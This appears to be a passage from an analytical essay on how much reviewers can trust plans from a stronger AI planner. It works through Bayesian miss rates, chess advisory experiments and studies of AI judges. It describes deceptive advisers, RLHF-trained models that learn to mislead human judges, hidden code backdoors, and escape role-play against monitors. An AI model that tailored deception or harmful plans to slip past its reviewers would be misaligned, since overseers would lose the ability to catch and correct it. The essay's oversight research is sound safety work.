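A planner can also fail because it starts with too few resources. Chess players sometimes even up a match by giving odds, which means the stronger side starts without some of its pieces. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the engine Komodo 5–1 in a match where Komodo started without one of its knights, according to a news report listed in the *‘AI chess’ directory* on the writer Gwern Branwen's website.

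The Elo formula can be used to estimate how much the knight mattered. It predicts a score of five out of six for a player rated about 280 points above the opponent. If Smerdon was 1,000 points weaker than the engine, he could have expected about 0.02 points from six games on equal terms. On that assumption, the missing knight was worth nearly 1,300 rating points. This estimate is rough because it is based on only six games.

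Komodo was still trying to win, and it played with its usual skill. Someone who had seen only its results from the normal starting position would have confidently predicted the wrong winner. Reviewers who trust a planner because its plans usually succeed can make the same mistake if the planner has far less money, time or equipment for a new plan than it had for earlier ones.

Playing at odds also takes a different skill. A side that is a queen down mostly has to win through its opponent's mistakes, but an engine that assumes the best reply to every move doesn't particularly favor the moves a human is most likely to answer badly. The directory lists posts from 2025 about versions of Leela made to give odds of a queen or other pieces, including one on the "adversarialness" of playing against the version without a queen.

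A commenter in the discussion of pinball similarly argued that even an infinitely intelligent Go player, if limited to legal moves, would lose to an average player who started with enough extra stones. The commenter concluded that people could control a powerful AI by limiting its information and equipment. Another replied that people who aren't worried about AI are trying to give it as many stones as they can. This matters to reviewers because the resources a plan requires are often easier to judge than its strategy. For example, a reviewer who doesn't understand why a medical plan needs access to a power station can still refuse that access.

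### Options that our wishes don't cover

Vincent Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that people would find it hard to instruct a superintelligence sensibly, even if it were obedient, foresaw the results correctly and had everything it needed. People give instructions using concepts they formed by thinking about the options they knew. A superintelligence would probably have options that no human had thought of, and people's concepts might fit those options badly.

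Conitzer can't give a direct example, because any option he could describe would be one that a human had thought of. Instead, he imagines that ants have got humans to serve them, and he writes short memoirs from the humans' point of view. In one, the humans do only the jobs that ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters. When a disease starts killing the ants, the humans carry on as usual, because studying disease was never one of their jobs.

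In another memoir the humans can act as they like, but they have come to want the satisfaction of killing an anteater near a colony. They cover much of the land with anteater farms, then drop the anteaters beside the ants' nests and spear them. The ants would have preferred no humans at all. The villagers had a similar problem with the marsh, but they could read the plan and object. The ants could not have forbidden anteater farms in advance, and nobody could explain the farms to them afterwards.

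Another memoir limits the humans to actions that ants can recognise. The humans identify a fungus that is killing the colonies and lead infected ants away, but they may not use an antifungal, because no ant could understand what it was, so many colonies collapse. Reviewers who sent back every plan they couldn't follow would impose much the same rule. Conitzer adds that the rule might not even prevent abuse, since the humans could lead ants towards an anteater just for the pleasure of killing it at the last moment.

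The humans could try to work out what the ants would want if they understood more. In the last memoir, a council does this and decides that some ants would like to travel at close to light speed to watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that there is a right answer. Ants that could understand the question would have to be very different from the ants whose wishes the council is trying to serve.

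This problem differs from the air conditioner example. The householder knew he wanted a cool house and only needed to find out whether the machine would cool it. An ant given a perfect forecast of the spaceship's journey would still have no view on whether to go.

Medicine has a milder example. For most of history, a person's heart and brain stopped working within minutes of each other, so a rule against taking the heart of a living person was clear. Then ventilators could keep hearts beating in patients whose brains had permanently stopped working, and surgeons learned to transplant hearts. Surgeons could no longer tell from the rule what to do with such a patient, because the people who held it had never had to decide which organ determined whether someone was alive. Doctors, lawyers and families argued about it, and many countries now count these patients as dead. People could settle the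 question because they could understand what a ventilator does.

Conitzer's argument therefore depends on whether people facing a superintelligence would be more like those families or more like the ants. He considers the possibility that AI will be only modestly smarter than us, so that people could still usefully take part in decisions if they studied hard and had help. He is sceptical, and suggests that quantum physics may already be near the limit of human comprehension, since we still have little intuitive grasp of it after a century. But physicists use the theory to make accurate predictions and build working devices, so people can judge some things that they can't picture.

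He thinks we are more likely to first face AI that is far better than us in some respects and worse in others. He says current ways of directing AI may suit such systems, even if they would fail with a true superintelligence. He also thinks people might feel more comfortable leaving decisions to a superintelligence if there are objective facts about right and wrong, because it would be more likely than we are to discover them. It would still have to be inclined to act on what it found, and we would have to be willing to accept the answer.

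Conitzer allows that people might settle for one of the more limited arrangements and do without some of what a superintelligence could offer. How much they would lose depends on what happens if they reject a plan. The ants could easily do without space travel, but the rule that protected them from actions they didn't understand also prevented them from getting the antifungal.

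## How much a reviewer's own check should count

The three views disagree partly about how likely the planner is to share the reviewer's goals, how often a planner with good goals does harm anyway, and how often a reviewer lets a harmful plan through. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, combines these into the chance that an approved plan is harmful. The numbers that follow are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real planner.

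Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that the planner's goals are good. A planner with good goals still produces a harmful plan 1% of the time, because it misjudges something, as KataGo misjudged the ring. A planner with bad goals produces one 95% of the time. In 1,000 such cases, each with a different planner, about 900 planners have good goals and produce 9 harmful plans. The other 100 produce 95. That makes 104 harmful plans, so the chance that a plan is harmful is 10.4% before the reviewer reads it.

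The reviewers approve 95% of sound plans, or 851 out of 896. The miss rate determines how many harmful plans they approve as well.

| Miss rate | Sound plans approved | Harmful plans approved | Chance that an approved plan is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 851 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 851 | 52 | 5.8% |
| 95% | 851 | 99 | 10.4% |

The reviewers miss 95% of harmful plans and approve sound plans at the same rate, so their approval doesn't change the risk that a plan is harmful. Confidence in an approved plan therefore depends entirely on trust in the planner. A reviewer who misses half of all harmful plans is a poor safeguard, but still nearly halves the risk.

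The same calculation is shorter in odds:

odds of harm after approval = odds of harm before × (miss rate ÷ approval rate for sound plans)

A low miss rate therefore means little by itself. A reviewer who rejects 95% of sound plans and 95% of harmful ones has a miss rate of only 5%, but 10.4% of the plans they approve are still harmful.

### What the stakes require

Whether a 0.6% chance of harm is acceptable depends on what the plan could gain or lose. Suppose a sound plan gains 10, a harmful one loses 1,000, and refusing leaves things as they are. If p is the chance of harm, approving is better than refusing on average only when 10 × (1 − p) is greater than 1,000 × p, so p must be below about 1%. Starting from a 10.4% chance of harm, the reviewer needs a miss rate below about 8% to bring p under that threshold.

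Doctors face a similar choice when they must decide whether to treat a patient without being certain of the diagnosis. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, describe the classic answer, which Pauker and Kassirer worked out. A doctor who can't do any more tests should treat only if the probability of disease is above

1 / (1 + B/H),

where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. If "the plan is sound" takes the place of "the patient has the disease", B is 10 and H is 1,000, and the threshold is 99%. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for people who mind harm more than they value an equal benefit. Reviewers who count harm double would need a miss rate below about 4%.

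If a harmful plan lost a million instead of 1,000, the miss rate would have to be below about 1 in 12,000. These numbers illustrate the weaker form of Yudkowsky's argument, that the reviewer learns something by reading the plan, but not enough. Even a miss rate of 8%, which means catching 92% of harmful plans, may be unachievable against a much stronger planner. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimates success rates between 9.4% and 51.7% for an overseer 400 rating points behind in simplified oversight games.

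A check is useful only if its result could change the decision. With 1,000 at stake and a miss rate of 50%, the reviewer should refuse even the plans that pass, so there is no point in reading them. When little is at stake, the manager may do better to approve every plan unread. Suppose a harmful plan for the warehouse would lose only 5. A reviewer with the same miss rate rejects about 45 sound plans and 52 harmful ones, and approving all of those would gain 450 and lose 260.

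In medicine, the two limits are called the "test threshold" and the "treatment threshold". According to *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease*, a disease below the test threshold is too unlikely to justify either testing or treatment, and above the treatment threshold a doctor can treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor uses the test result to decide whether to treat.

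### Trading trust against inspection

A reviewer who trusts the planner more can accept a less thorough check. The next table varies only the reviewer's confidence in the planner's goals and keeps the other assumptions, including a gain of 10 and a loss of 1,000.

| Confidence that the goals are good | Chance of harm before the check | Miss rate must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48% | 1% |
| 80% | 19.8% | 4% |
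| 90% | 10.4% | 8% |
| 95% | 5.7% | 16% |
| 99% | 1.9% | 48% |
| 100% | 1% | 94% |

A reviewer who is 99% sure of the planner's goals can tolerate missing about six times as many harmful plans as one who is 90% sure. Conversely, a reviewer who misses only 5% of harmful plans needs to be just 84% sure of the planner's goals.

Even complete confidence in a planner's goals doesn't quite justify approving a plan unread. A planner with good goals does harm once in a hundred plans, a loss of 1,000, while the other ninety-nine plans gain 990 in total. The remaining risk comes from the planner's mistakes, so checking the plan might reduce it, but learning more about the planner's goals can't.

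### A step nobody can explain

These tables treat trust and inspection as separate, but how a reviewer interprets a plan depends partly on who wrote it. Suppose a planner proposes a vaccination campaign that includes renting a laboratory, and the reviewers can't see why the campaign needs one. If the planner shares their goals, it has probably noticed a problem they missed, such as doses spoiling on the way to the clinics. If it doesn't share their goals, it may want the laboratory for something they would never allow. In Arbital's chess example, the interpretation of a strange move also depends on whether Deep Blue or RandomBlue made it, but the worst either can do is lose a game.

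The reviewers therefore can't score the step first and add their trust in the planner afterwards. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) compares two mathematical models of this problem. In one of them, by Bovens and Hartmann, a reliable source reports the truth and an unreliable one answers as if by tossing a coin. Suppose the reviewers think there is only a 10% chance that the campaign needs a laboratory, and are 90% sure that the planner is reliable. If the planner then tells them that the laboratory is necessary, their belief that it is should rise from 10% to 68%, and their trust in the planner should fall from 90% to 64%.

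The other model, by Olsson and Angere, also allows for "anti-reliable" sources, whose claims are evidence for the opposite, such as a used-car dealer who praises the worse of two cars. If the 10% doubt is about a planner that always states the opposite of the truth, both figures become 50%. If the reviewers take this to mean that the planner's goals are equally likely to be good or bad, they would need a miss rate of about 1% instead of 8%.

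People seem to reason roughly this way without being asked to. In experiments by Collins and colleagues, participants read expected claims (drink plenty for a severe cough) or unexpected ones (take valium for it) from either a nurse or a drug addict. They revised their opinion of the source based on how expected the claim was, and gave more weight to claims from sources they thought more reliable.

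But a reviewer facing a much more capable planner should be careful about losing trust this way. By Vinge's Principle, even a planner with excellent goals will often do things the reviewer didn't expect. If good and bad planners are equally likely to include an unexplained laboratory, its presence is no evidence about the planner's goals, and trust should stay at 90%. The laboratory then has a 90% chance of being a clever precaution and a 10% chance of being something dangerous.

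An explanation the reviewers can check would help. *MONA* (2025), which proposes training AI systems on an overseer's approval, says that requiring overseers to be able to complete the whole plan themselves is probably too conservative. A less strict rule, which the paper still considers quite safe, is to approve an action only insofar as the overseer can see why it helps. Under that rule, the planner could keep the laboratory if it showed the reviewers the spoiled doses.

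A step the reviewers know is harmful is much stronger evidence about the planner. In the original example, 95 of the 104 harmful plans come from planners with bad goals. Once the reviewers confirm that a plan is harmful, their trust in the planner should fall from 90% to about 9%. They could send the plan back and ask for another, as Christiano suggests for programs he can't follow, but the next plan from the same planner would have an 87% chance of being harmful.

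### Where the miss rate comes from

A planner that can model the reviewer can work out which harmful plans the reviewer would approve and propose one of those. The reviewer's miss rate on honest errors may therefore be far lower than its miss rate on plans written by a planner with bad goals.

Only 9 of the 104 harmful plans are honest errors. If reviewers miss 5% of those but 50% of the plans from planners with bad goals, the chance that an approved plan is harmful is 5.3%, rather than the 0.6% it would be if they missed 5% of all harmful plans. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* gives the example of an employer whose checks catch innocent bugs in an employee's code but miss deliberately hidden ones. The checks may still be good enough if the employer also has reason to think the employee isn't hiding anything.

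He makes a similar point about an alibi. A detective believes Bob's story about the night of a murder partly because it is so detailed and consistent, and Bob probably couldn't invent a false story that good. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could, so the same story would be much weaker evidence. A reviewer who is impressed by how thoroughly a plan answers every objection should ask whether a planner with bad goals could have written it just as well.

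The problem can arise even if the planner isn't trying to deceive anyone. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that training an AI on human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they don't. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found such an effect in small language models. After one such round of training, people accepted 65% of wrong answers, up from 41%.

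Reviewers also have to allow for being wrong about their own miss rate. Suppose they think there is an 80% chance that it is 5% and a 20% chance that it is 50%. Their average miss rate is then 14%, which puts the risk after approval at 1.7%, too high for the stakes in the example. They would have to be about 93% sure of the 5% rate for approval to be worthwhile. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) looks for a more cautious calculation that an AI system's guardrail could make while the system runs. Since the true probability of harm is unknown, the method weighs different theories of the world by how well they fit the data, and uses them to put a bound on that probability.

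Trust can raise the miss rate. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 cancer cases and 50 normal ones to a hospital's ordinary breast screening over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 together, so half the cases they saw were cancers. Expert readers missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during ordinary screening, where cancer was rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search and found that people could tell rare targets from other things about as well as common ones, but wanted more evidence before reporting them. This shift was larger when people learned after each attempt whether they had been right.

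Looking for a tumour in an image is very different from reading a plan, but if plan reviewers behave like people searching for tumours, they will become less likely to report a problem as a planner earns their trust. For a reviewer who misses 10% of harmful plans, going from 90% to 95% confidence in the planner's goals should halve the risk after approval, from 1.2% to 0.6%. If that confidence also made the reviewer miss 20%, the risk would return to almost 1.2%.

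Adding a second reviewer helps only if the two tend to miss different things. If each misses 25% of harmful plans, their misses are independent and both must approve, about 6% of harmful plans get through, and the risk falls from about 3% to 0.8%. If they miss the same plans, the risk stays at about 3%. Bowkis and colleagues describe the same danger using the case of ten research papers that each seem to show an AI system is safe but all rely on one mistaken assumption. They expect AI systems that share training data and internal weights to make this worse, which is a reason not to count ten copies of a model as ten reviewers.

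### When trust is forced

A reviewer who can't tell harmful plans from sound ones doesn't have to trust the planner if the loss from refusing is acceptable. In the original example, approving plans unread would lose 95 on average, while refusing them would lose nothing.

Now suppose there is an epidemic, and doing nothing would lose 100. Approving an unread plan still loses 95 on average, so it is now the better choice, even though the plan has a 10.4% chance of being harmful. The reviewer has to trust the planner because the check is useless and refusing would be worse.

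Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, study a milder version of this in companies. A boss has the formal authority to overrule a subordinate, but if she knows too little about the possible projects, she does best to rubber-stamp his proposal, because she might pick something worse. He then has what they call real authority. How much she loses depends on how closely his interests match hers, much as the reviewer's risk depends on the planner's goals. But they generally assume that the subordinate's favourite project is still worth something to the boss on average, which a reviewer can't assume about a planner with bad goals.

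They also show that a boss can lose real authority because she has too many projects to look at or too little time to decide. Company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to accept it. Reviewers could lose authority in the same way, even over plans they could understand, if the planner produces them faster than anyone can read them.

Even a mediocre check is valuable in the epidemic example. If the reviewer misses half of all harmful plans but refuses the ones they catch, the average loss falls from 95 to 53. If they miss only 5%, it falls to 11. The reviewer still has to trust the planner about whatever they can't check, but their approval now depends partly on the plan's content. It rests on trust alone only if they would approve a harmful plan as readily as a sound one, and they have to do that only if refusing would lead to a greater loss than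 approving blindly.

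## What experiments show about judging a stronger agent's choices

Chess is useful for measuring how often reviewers approve bad choices, because an engine can identify the bad moves after the game. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposed building chess advisers that might be deceptive, so that people could practise dealing with untrustworthy machines with nothing at stake. Experimenters could vary the strength of the players, the length of the adviser's messages and the chance that the adviser was friendly. The paper also warned that developers who outsmarted a chess adviser might wrongly conclude that they could handle a far more powerful system.

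### Deception Chess

In 2023 a few volunteers tried something similar with human advisers. A LessWrong user called Zane organised the game, *Deception Chess*, after a suggestion by Yudkowsky. A weak player faces a computer with help from three stronger players, two of whom are secretly trying to make the player lose. The advisers explain their suggested moves and argue with one another in a text chat. They can't use engines, because they would then be passing on moves they didn't understand.

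Alex, the player in the first game, was rated very roughly 800 to 900, and the advisers about 1500 to 1600. Zane thought this gap was too small, and he couldn't find a computer opponent that would always beat Alex and always lose to the advisers. He settled for one he estimated at 1200 to 1300. By the Elo formula, a player rated 400 points below an opponent is expected to score about 9%, so Alex would probably have lost without help. With the advisers' help, Alex won in about two and a half hours.

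Alex did play some of the liars' moves. On move 17 one of them suggested a pawn advance that turned out to be Alex's first big mistake, and Zane, the honest adviser, missed the refutation too. On move 21 Zane wanted to bring the queen to the centre. The other liar argued that the queen could get trapped there and that the suggestion was probably a plot. Alex believed him and played a quieter move. The liar had made up the danger, but an engine later confirmed that the queen could have been trapped, so his advice had helped Alex.

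Alex judged the moves well enough to win, but at the end he put 70% on that liar being the honest adviser. He had concentrated on whether each move was good rather than on who was lying, and had taken agreement among all three advisers as a strong signal. He said he recognised many good moves he would not have thought of, which fits Christiano's claim that checking is easier than producing. The liar had been giving mostly honest advice so that he could betray Alex later, and thought he could quite likely have done it if the computer had held out for another fifteen moves.

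Meanwhile, Zane, the honest adviser, lost trust over a move he sincerely recommended. Near the end, he suggested giving up a pawn to reach an endgame he thought was clearly winning. Everyone was suspicious of the sacrifice, so Alex played something else. Zane later wondered whether he should have kept such suspicious-looking moves to himself.

It is hard to tell a strong adviser from a weaker one by looking at a few moves. A lead of 300 rating points shows up reasonably well in the results of whole games. If a game were the sum of 30 equally important decisions, that lead would be about √30, or 5.5, times harder to see in a single move, so it would take a lead of about 1,600 points to show up as clearly. In practice, several moves are often about equally good, and a few important decisions determine the result.

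The second game had a turning point of that kind. The player was new to chess, the advisers were all rated roughly 1900 on Chess.com, and the computer's listed rating of 1400 was somewhat inflated. On move 22, one of the liars suggested taking a rook with a knight. The honest adviser insisted that this was a horrible blunder, but time was running out and the beginner took the rook immediately. The computer captured his queen on its next move and checkmated him on move 34.

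Afterwards the beginner was sure that the adviser who suggested the capture had been lying. He hadn't realised that there were two liars, but once Zane told him, he picked the other one correctly with 90% confidence. So the player who won was wrong about his advisers, and the player who lost was right about his. (Losing a queen on someone's advice does make it easier to see that they were lying.)

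Zane thought it worrying that the liars did better when the skill gap was wider. The advisers could hardly discuss more than a move or two ahead with a beginner, so they argued from general principles, which made it harder for the honest adviser to justify his suggestions. But the beginner also misunderstood the notation and played at least one move by mistake. Readers disagreed about whether this spoiled the test. One argued that the experiment should include people who are confused and short of time. Another replied that someone who keeps mixing up the notation would lose even with three honest advisers. Testing the same beginner with three honest advisers would settle the matter.

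Zane later remarked that he "never actually got beyond organizing two games". One win and one loss are too few to estimate a miss rate or how it changes with the skill gap. The format is also easier for the player than some real decisions, because he can see how earlier advice turned out. Alex noted who had recommended the moves that got him into trouble, but someone reviewing a plan that can only be tried once has no earlier outcomes to learn from.

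### Questions, warnings and suspicion

A follow-up the same month, *AI debate*, let readers judge single positions. The author wrote the parts of two "AI" advisers, one honest and one deceptive. In one position, readers could question both before choosing a move. One reader, who gave his Chess.com rating as about 1450, asked several careful questions and bluffed that he would ignore both advisers to see how they reacted. He was 75% confident in the deceptive one and played its move. The engine evaluated the position as two pawns in his favour after the honest adviser's move and two pawns against him after the move he chose.

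He had asked about the lines that worried him. He never asked the honest adviser about the capture that refuted his choice, because he had accepted the deceptive adviser's claim that it didn't work. When he later analysed the position with an engine, he still couldn't see why Black was winning, even after six more moves by each side. If he had asked about the capture, he would have learned that the advisers disagreed, but he might not have known which to believe.

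For the other position, readers had a fixed written debate. Three readers who gave a final answer, including one rated 2100, all preferred the weaker move. The author acknowledged that the two moves were close in strength and that the 2100 player was better than he was. The readers therefore faced someone who knew the answer, which is a different advantage from being better at chess.

*Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) reports a larger chess experiment with AI agents in place of people. Four agents analyse a position, discuss it and vote on a move, playing against Stockfish set to a rating of 2200. In some games one agent is an imposter who argues for a weak move, and in some games every agent reads a warning that there may be an imposter. Each condition had 20 games. The table gives the median final score for the agents' side in hundredths of a pawn, on a scale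 where a single agent deciding alone scored 0.

| | No imposter | One imposter |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | +198 | −116 |
| Warning | +46.5 | +72 |

Without a warning, one imposter made the group perform worse than a lone agent. A warning let the group cope with the imposter, but when every agent was honest, it removed most of the benefit of working together. If we treat these medians as averages, the warning is worth giving only when the chance of an imposter is above about 45%. An overseer's estimate of how likely each agent was to be an imposter didn't help an honest group either, and the group's score fell to +93.

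The +72 is higher than the +46.5, but an imposter surely doesn't help, and a difference that small over only 20 games could be chance. These games also measure the harm done by suspicion, not the effect of a skill gap. Suspicion would harm a human reviewer by leading them to reject good plans, as happened with Zane's pawn sacrifice.

### Grandmasters and AlphaZero

A stronger player's move can be hard to judge even when nobody is lying. The best-known example is move 37 by DeepMind's program AlphaGo in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes the move as a complete surprise to Lee and the commentators. Some commentators at first took it for a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game, and people still discuss the move as an example of machine knowledge that humans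 lacked. A human reviewer with veto power might well have rejected it, and the miss rate doesn't count good moves that a reviewer rejects.

Go players have since taken up many of the programs' ideas, including early corner invasions that teachers used to discourage. People can therefore change their minds about a stronger player's moves, though some may copy a move without seeing why it is good.

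Schut and colleagues tested understanding more directly, using AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for patterns that went with particular plans, and kept those that carried information missing from human games and that another AI system could learn from examples. They turned each of these patterns, which they call concepts, into a set of chess puzzles.

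Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700. Each grandmaster first tried to solve a set of puzzles, then saw AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles with its calculations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

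| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The four grandmasters' combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 52. Luck alone would seldom produce such a rise if the two sets of puzzles were equally hard, but Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty. There was also no comparison group, because all four grandmasters saw the solutions. The fourth grandmaster improved by a single puzzle.

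In one position, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero instead moved it two squares further, provoking a pawn move from Black, and then brought it back. The pawn move weakened the shelter of Black's king, which made a queen sacrifice possible a few moves later. After reading the calculation, the grandmaster called the idea clever and explained how the pawn move had harmed Black's position. This grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before seeing the solutions, and afterwards solved two of the four new ones.

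The grandmasters did not always learn from AlphaZero. One considered AlphaZero's pawn advance but rejected it because Black could reply with a rook move that seemed to keep an extra pawn. AlphaZero rated the rook as badly placed there and kept advancing. Several times a grandmaster mentioned AlphaZero's move in the written comments but chose a different one, perhaps because familiar strategies were hard to give up.

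Top engines are rated about 800 points above players like these, a slightly larger gap than the one between the advisers and Alex. Yet the grandmasters could follow a dozen moves of calculation, while a reader of *AI debate* felt lost after three. How much the weaker side can follow therefore depends on how much it already knows as well as on the rating gap.

The experiment didn't measure how often the grandmasters would mistake a plausible but losing line for a good one, because every solution they saw came from AlphaZero at its best. Schut and colleagues had also filtered out ideas that another AI system couldn't learn, so the results don't show how much of AlphaZero's play people could come to understand.

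### Hurried readers and persuasive answers

Studies of language models have produced many more judgements, including judgements of wrong answers. Wen and colleagues found that training a model on approval raised the share of its wrong answers that people accepted. In one kind of experiment, 35 people read a story and, with the help of a model's argument, decided which of two answers to a question about it was correct. In the other, ten students with programming experience decided whether a model's program worked, and could run it and write their own tests.

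On the story questions, people's error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% after the model's training, which is worse than guessing at random. On the programs it rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, and the students accepted 47.9% of the wrong programs, up from 29.6%. The students spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain the increase. The trained model wrote tangled programs that were harder to read and that passed the simple tests people tend to write. In one example, an incorrect program passed all of the student's tests but only 27% of the full set.

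The models were small and not clearly more capable than the people judging them. The stories were about 5,000 tokens long, or somewhat under 4,000 words, which most people need around 15 minutes to read. The judges had three minutes, so the experiment measured how well people judge when they are short of time. Wen and colleagues say they didn't vary the judges' ability.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later criticized this training in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The automatic judge also scored the model's answers in training without access to the story. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct.

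They then repeated the training in one of the three settings with the full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained approval at the expense of accuracy. With the short stories and the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the misleading effect didn't return, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. The original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because human judges often lack information too.

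Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the tests on people, so the original figures still describe how often hurried readers accepted those particular wrong answers. It is now unclear whether ordinary training would produce such answers. They accept that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that this experiment shows how strong the effect is.

Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. On a model trained to insert flaws on purpose, it scored 99.3% on a scale where guessing gets 50%. It did little better than guessing on the models trained on approval, which nobody had told to deceive anyone. A check that catches deliberate sabotage may therefore miss errors that merely look right.

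### When the author of the answer gets stronger

*Variation in Verification* (2025) varied the strength of both the language models that answered questions and the models that judged each answer. As the answering models got stronger, the judges accepted nearly all of their correct answers but caught fewer of their wrong ones. Weak models' errors were easier to detect because, for example, the models contradicted themselves. A strong model that overlooked a case early on reasoned consistently from there and produced a coherent argument for a wrong answer.

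These errors are unintentional, and a stronger author also makes fewer of them, so the answers that pass may still be more reliable. In an invented example, a weak model is wrong 40% of the time, and the judge accepts 20% of its wrong answers and 95% of its right ones. About 12% of the accepted answers are wrong. A strong model is wrong only 10% of the time, but the judge accepts 60% of its wrong answers and 99% of its right ones, so about 6% of the accepted answers are wrong. The judge is better off with the strong model, but checking its answers removes less than half of the risk, compared with more than two thirds for the weak model, so the judge's confidence depends more on the model's record and less on having read the answer.

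AI judges struggle to find faults in longer pieces of work, even when the faults have been planted. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) used pairs of records from AI research agents, identical except for one part that had been deliberately damaged. The best judge, GPT-5.3-codex, detected 54.5% of the faults in how an agent had used its tools and 47.5% of those in the final report. Judges also differed in the kinds of fault they noticed, so an average score can hide a judge's weakness at detecting a particular kind.

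*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) looked at actions rather than answers, using the tau2-bench benchmark, where AI agents deal with simulated customers. Two people labelled 120 episodes and independently agreed on ten cases of an agent committing too early. Both AI judges passed all ten, while the benchmark's automatic scoring failed them all. With so few cases, the judges' true miss rate on such errors could be as low as about 75%.

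The researchers also tried stronger judges and gave them the written policy the agents were supposed to follow. The policy made no difference to the weaker judge, and it made the stronger one stricter but no better at telling good episodes from bad.

An AI judge may also be lenient towards systems like itself. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.9 between similarity and score. This is another reason not to count similar models as separate reviewers.

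### Models told to get past a guard

The clearest attempt to measure deliberate deception against a capability gap is *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, the source of the estimates mentioned earlier for an overseer 400 points behind. In its four games, one model plays a guard and another tries to defeat it:

- **Mafia.** Five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
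- **Debate.** Two models argue for opposite answers, and the guard decides who is right.
- **Backdoor Code.** A model hides a malicious change in a program that must still pass its normal tests, and the guard inspects the program.
- **Wargames.** An AI system at a fictional company tries to escape while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates what happens.

The estimated success rates for the guard's side were 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. These estimates allow for a chain of guards, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next. The 400 points are on a general scale based on which chatbot answers people prefer, so they don't measure skill at the games.

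These rates come from curves fitted to the results, not from counting how often guards won at that gap. In the Backdoor Code games that the models actually played, even the strongest attackers barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest guards. Stronger attackers won more often only because more of their backdoors worked, and their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the guard. In *Variation in Verification*, by contrast, the wrong answers themselves became harder to spot. The backdoors were simple, often obvious to a human, and confined to short programs, so the result may not hold for an attacker who can spread a backdoor over many files.

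Debate looks better for the reviewer. Stronger guards judged better, and stronger debaters were no harder to judge, as one would expect when two equally strong models argue against each other. But this assumes that they are opponents, and Yudkowsky objects that advanced systems might cooperate. In Deception Chess, too, the liars were on the same side, and they always outnumbered the honest adviser.

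The researchers also tested their method on a game in which players take turns counting and try to be the one who says "21". Stronger models did better only until they found the winning strategy. In a game like that, a guard could catch up with any opponent, as an adult can at tic-tac-toe.

### Plans that people would carry out

None of these experiments asked reviewers to approve a plan that somebody then carried out in the real world. The tau2-bench agents come closest because they take actions, but their customers are simulated. The escape in Wargames is role-played, which the researchers point out is very different from actually escaping. A language model decides whether the escape works, and it reused the same invented scientist, Dr. Sharma, in 12% of the games.

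Part of the reason is that experimenters need a way to check the answers. Chess engines can check moves, the programming problems had hidden tests, and people with no time limit had already settled the answers to the story questions. Legislators who approved the wage subsidy would wait years to find out whether they had been right, and if they rejected it, they would never find out.

An experimenter could instead plant a harmful step in a realistic plan, as *Time to REFLECT* did with research reports. This would measure how often reviewers miss harms that the experimenter understands. It would be less useful for steps like the air conditioner, because a tenth-century experimenter could not have known that the ammonia was dangerous and so could not have planted it as a test.

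## What it takes to trust a planner without foreseeing its acts

The tenth-century householder who can't understand the drawing has to judge the person who brought it. To approve the machine, he must believe something general about her, for example that she never installs anything that would hurt a family. This belief has to cover machines she hasn't thought of yet, so he can't form it by reviewing her plans one at a time.

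To study how anyone could justify trusting a planner without foreseeing its acts, researchers chose the simplest case they could find, an agent that designs its own successor. The agent can read the successor's entire program and give the successor exactly the goal the agent has. A human reviewer can usually do neither, so a difficulty that arises in this case is likely to arise for the reviewer too.

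### A statement about every action

Suppose a program manages a town's reservoir, and its goal is that the town never runs out of water. It is considering replacing itself with a more capable version. By Vinge's Principle, it can't work out in advance how far the successor will open the sluice in every kind of weather.

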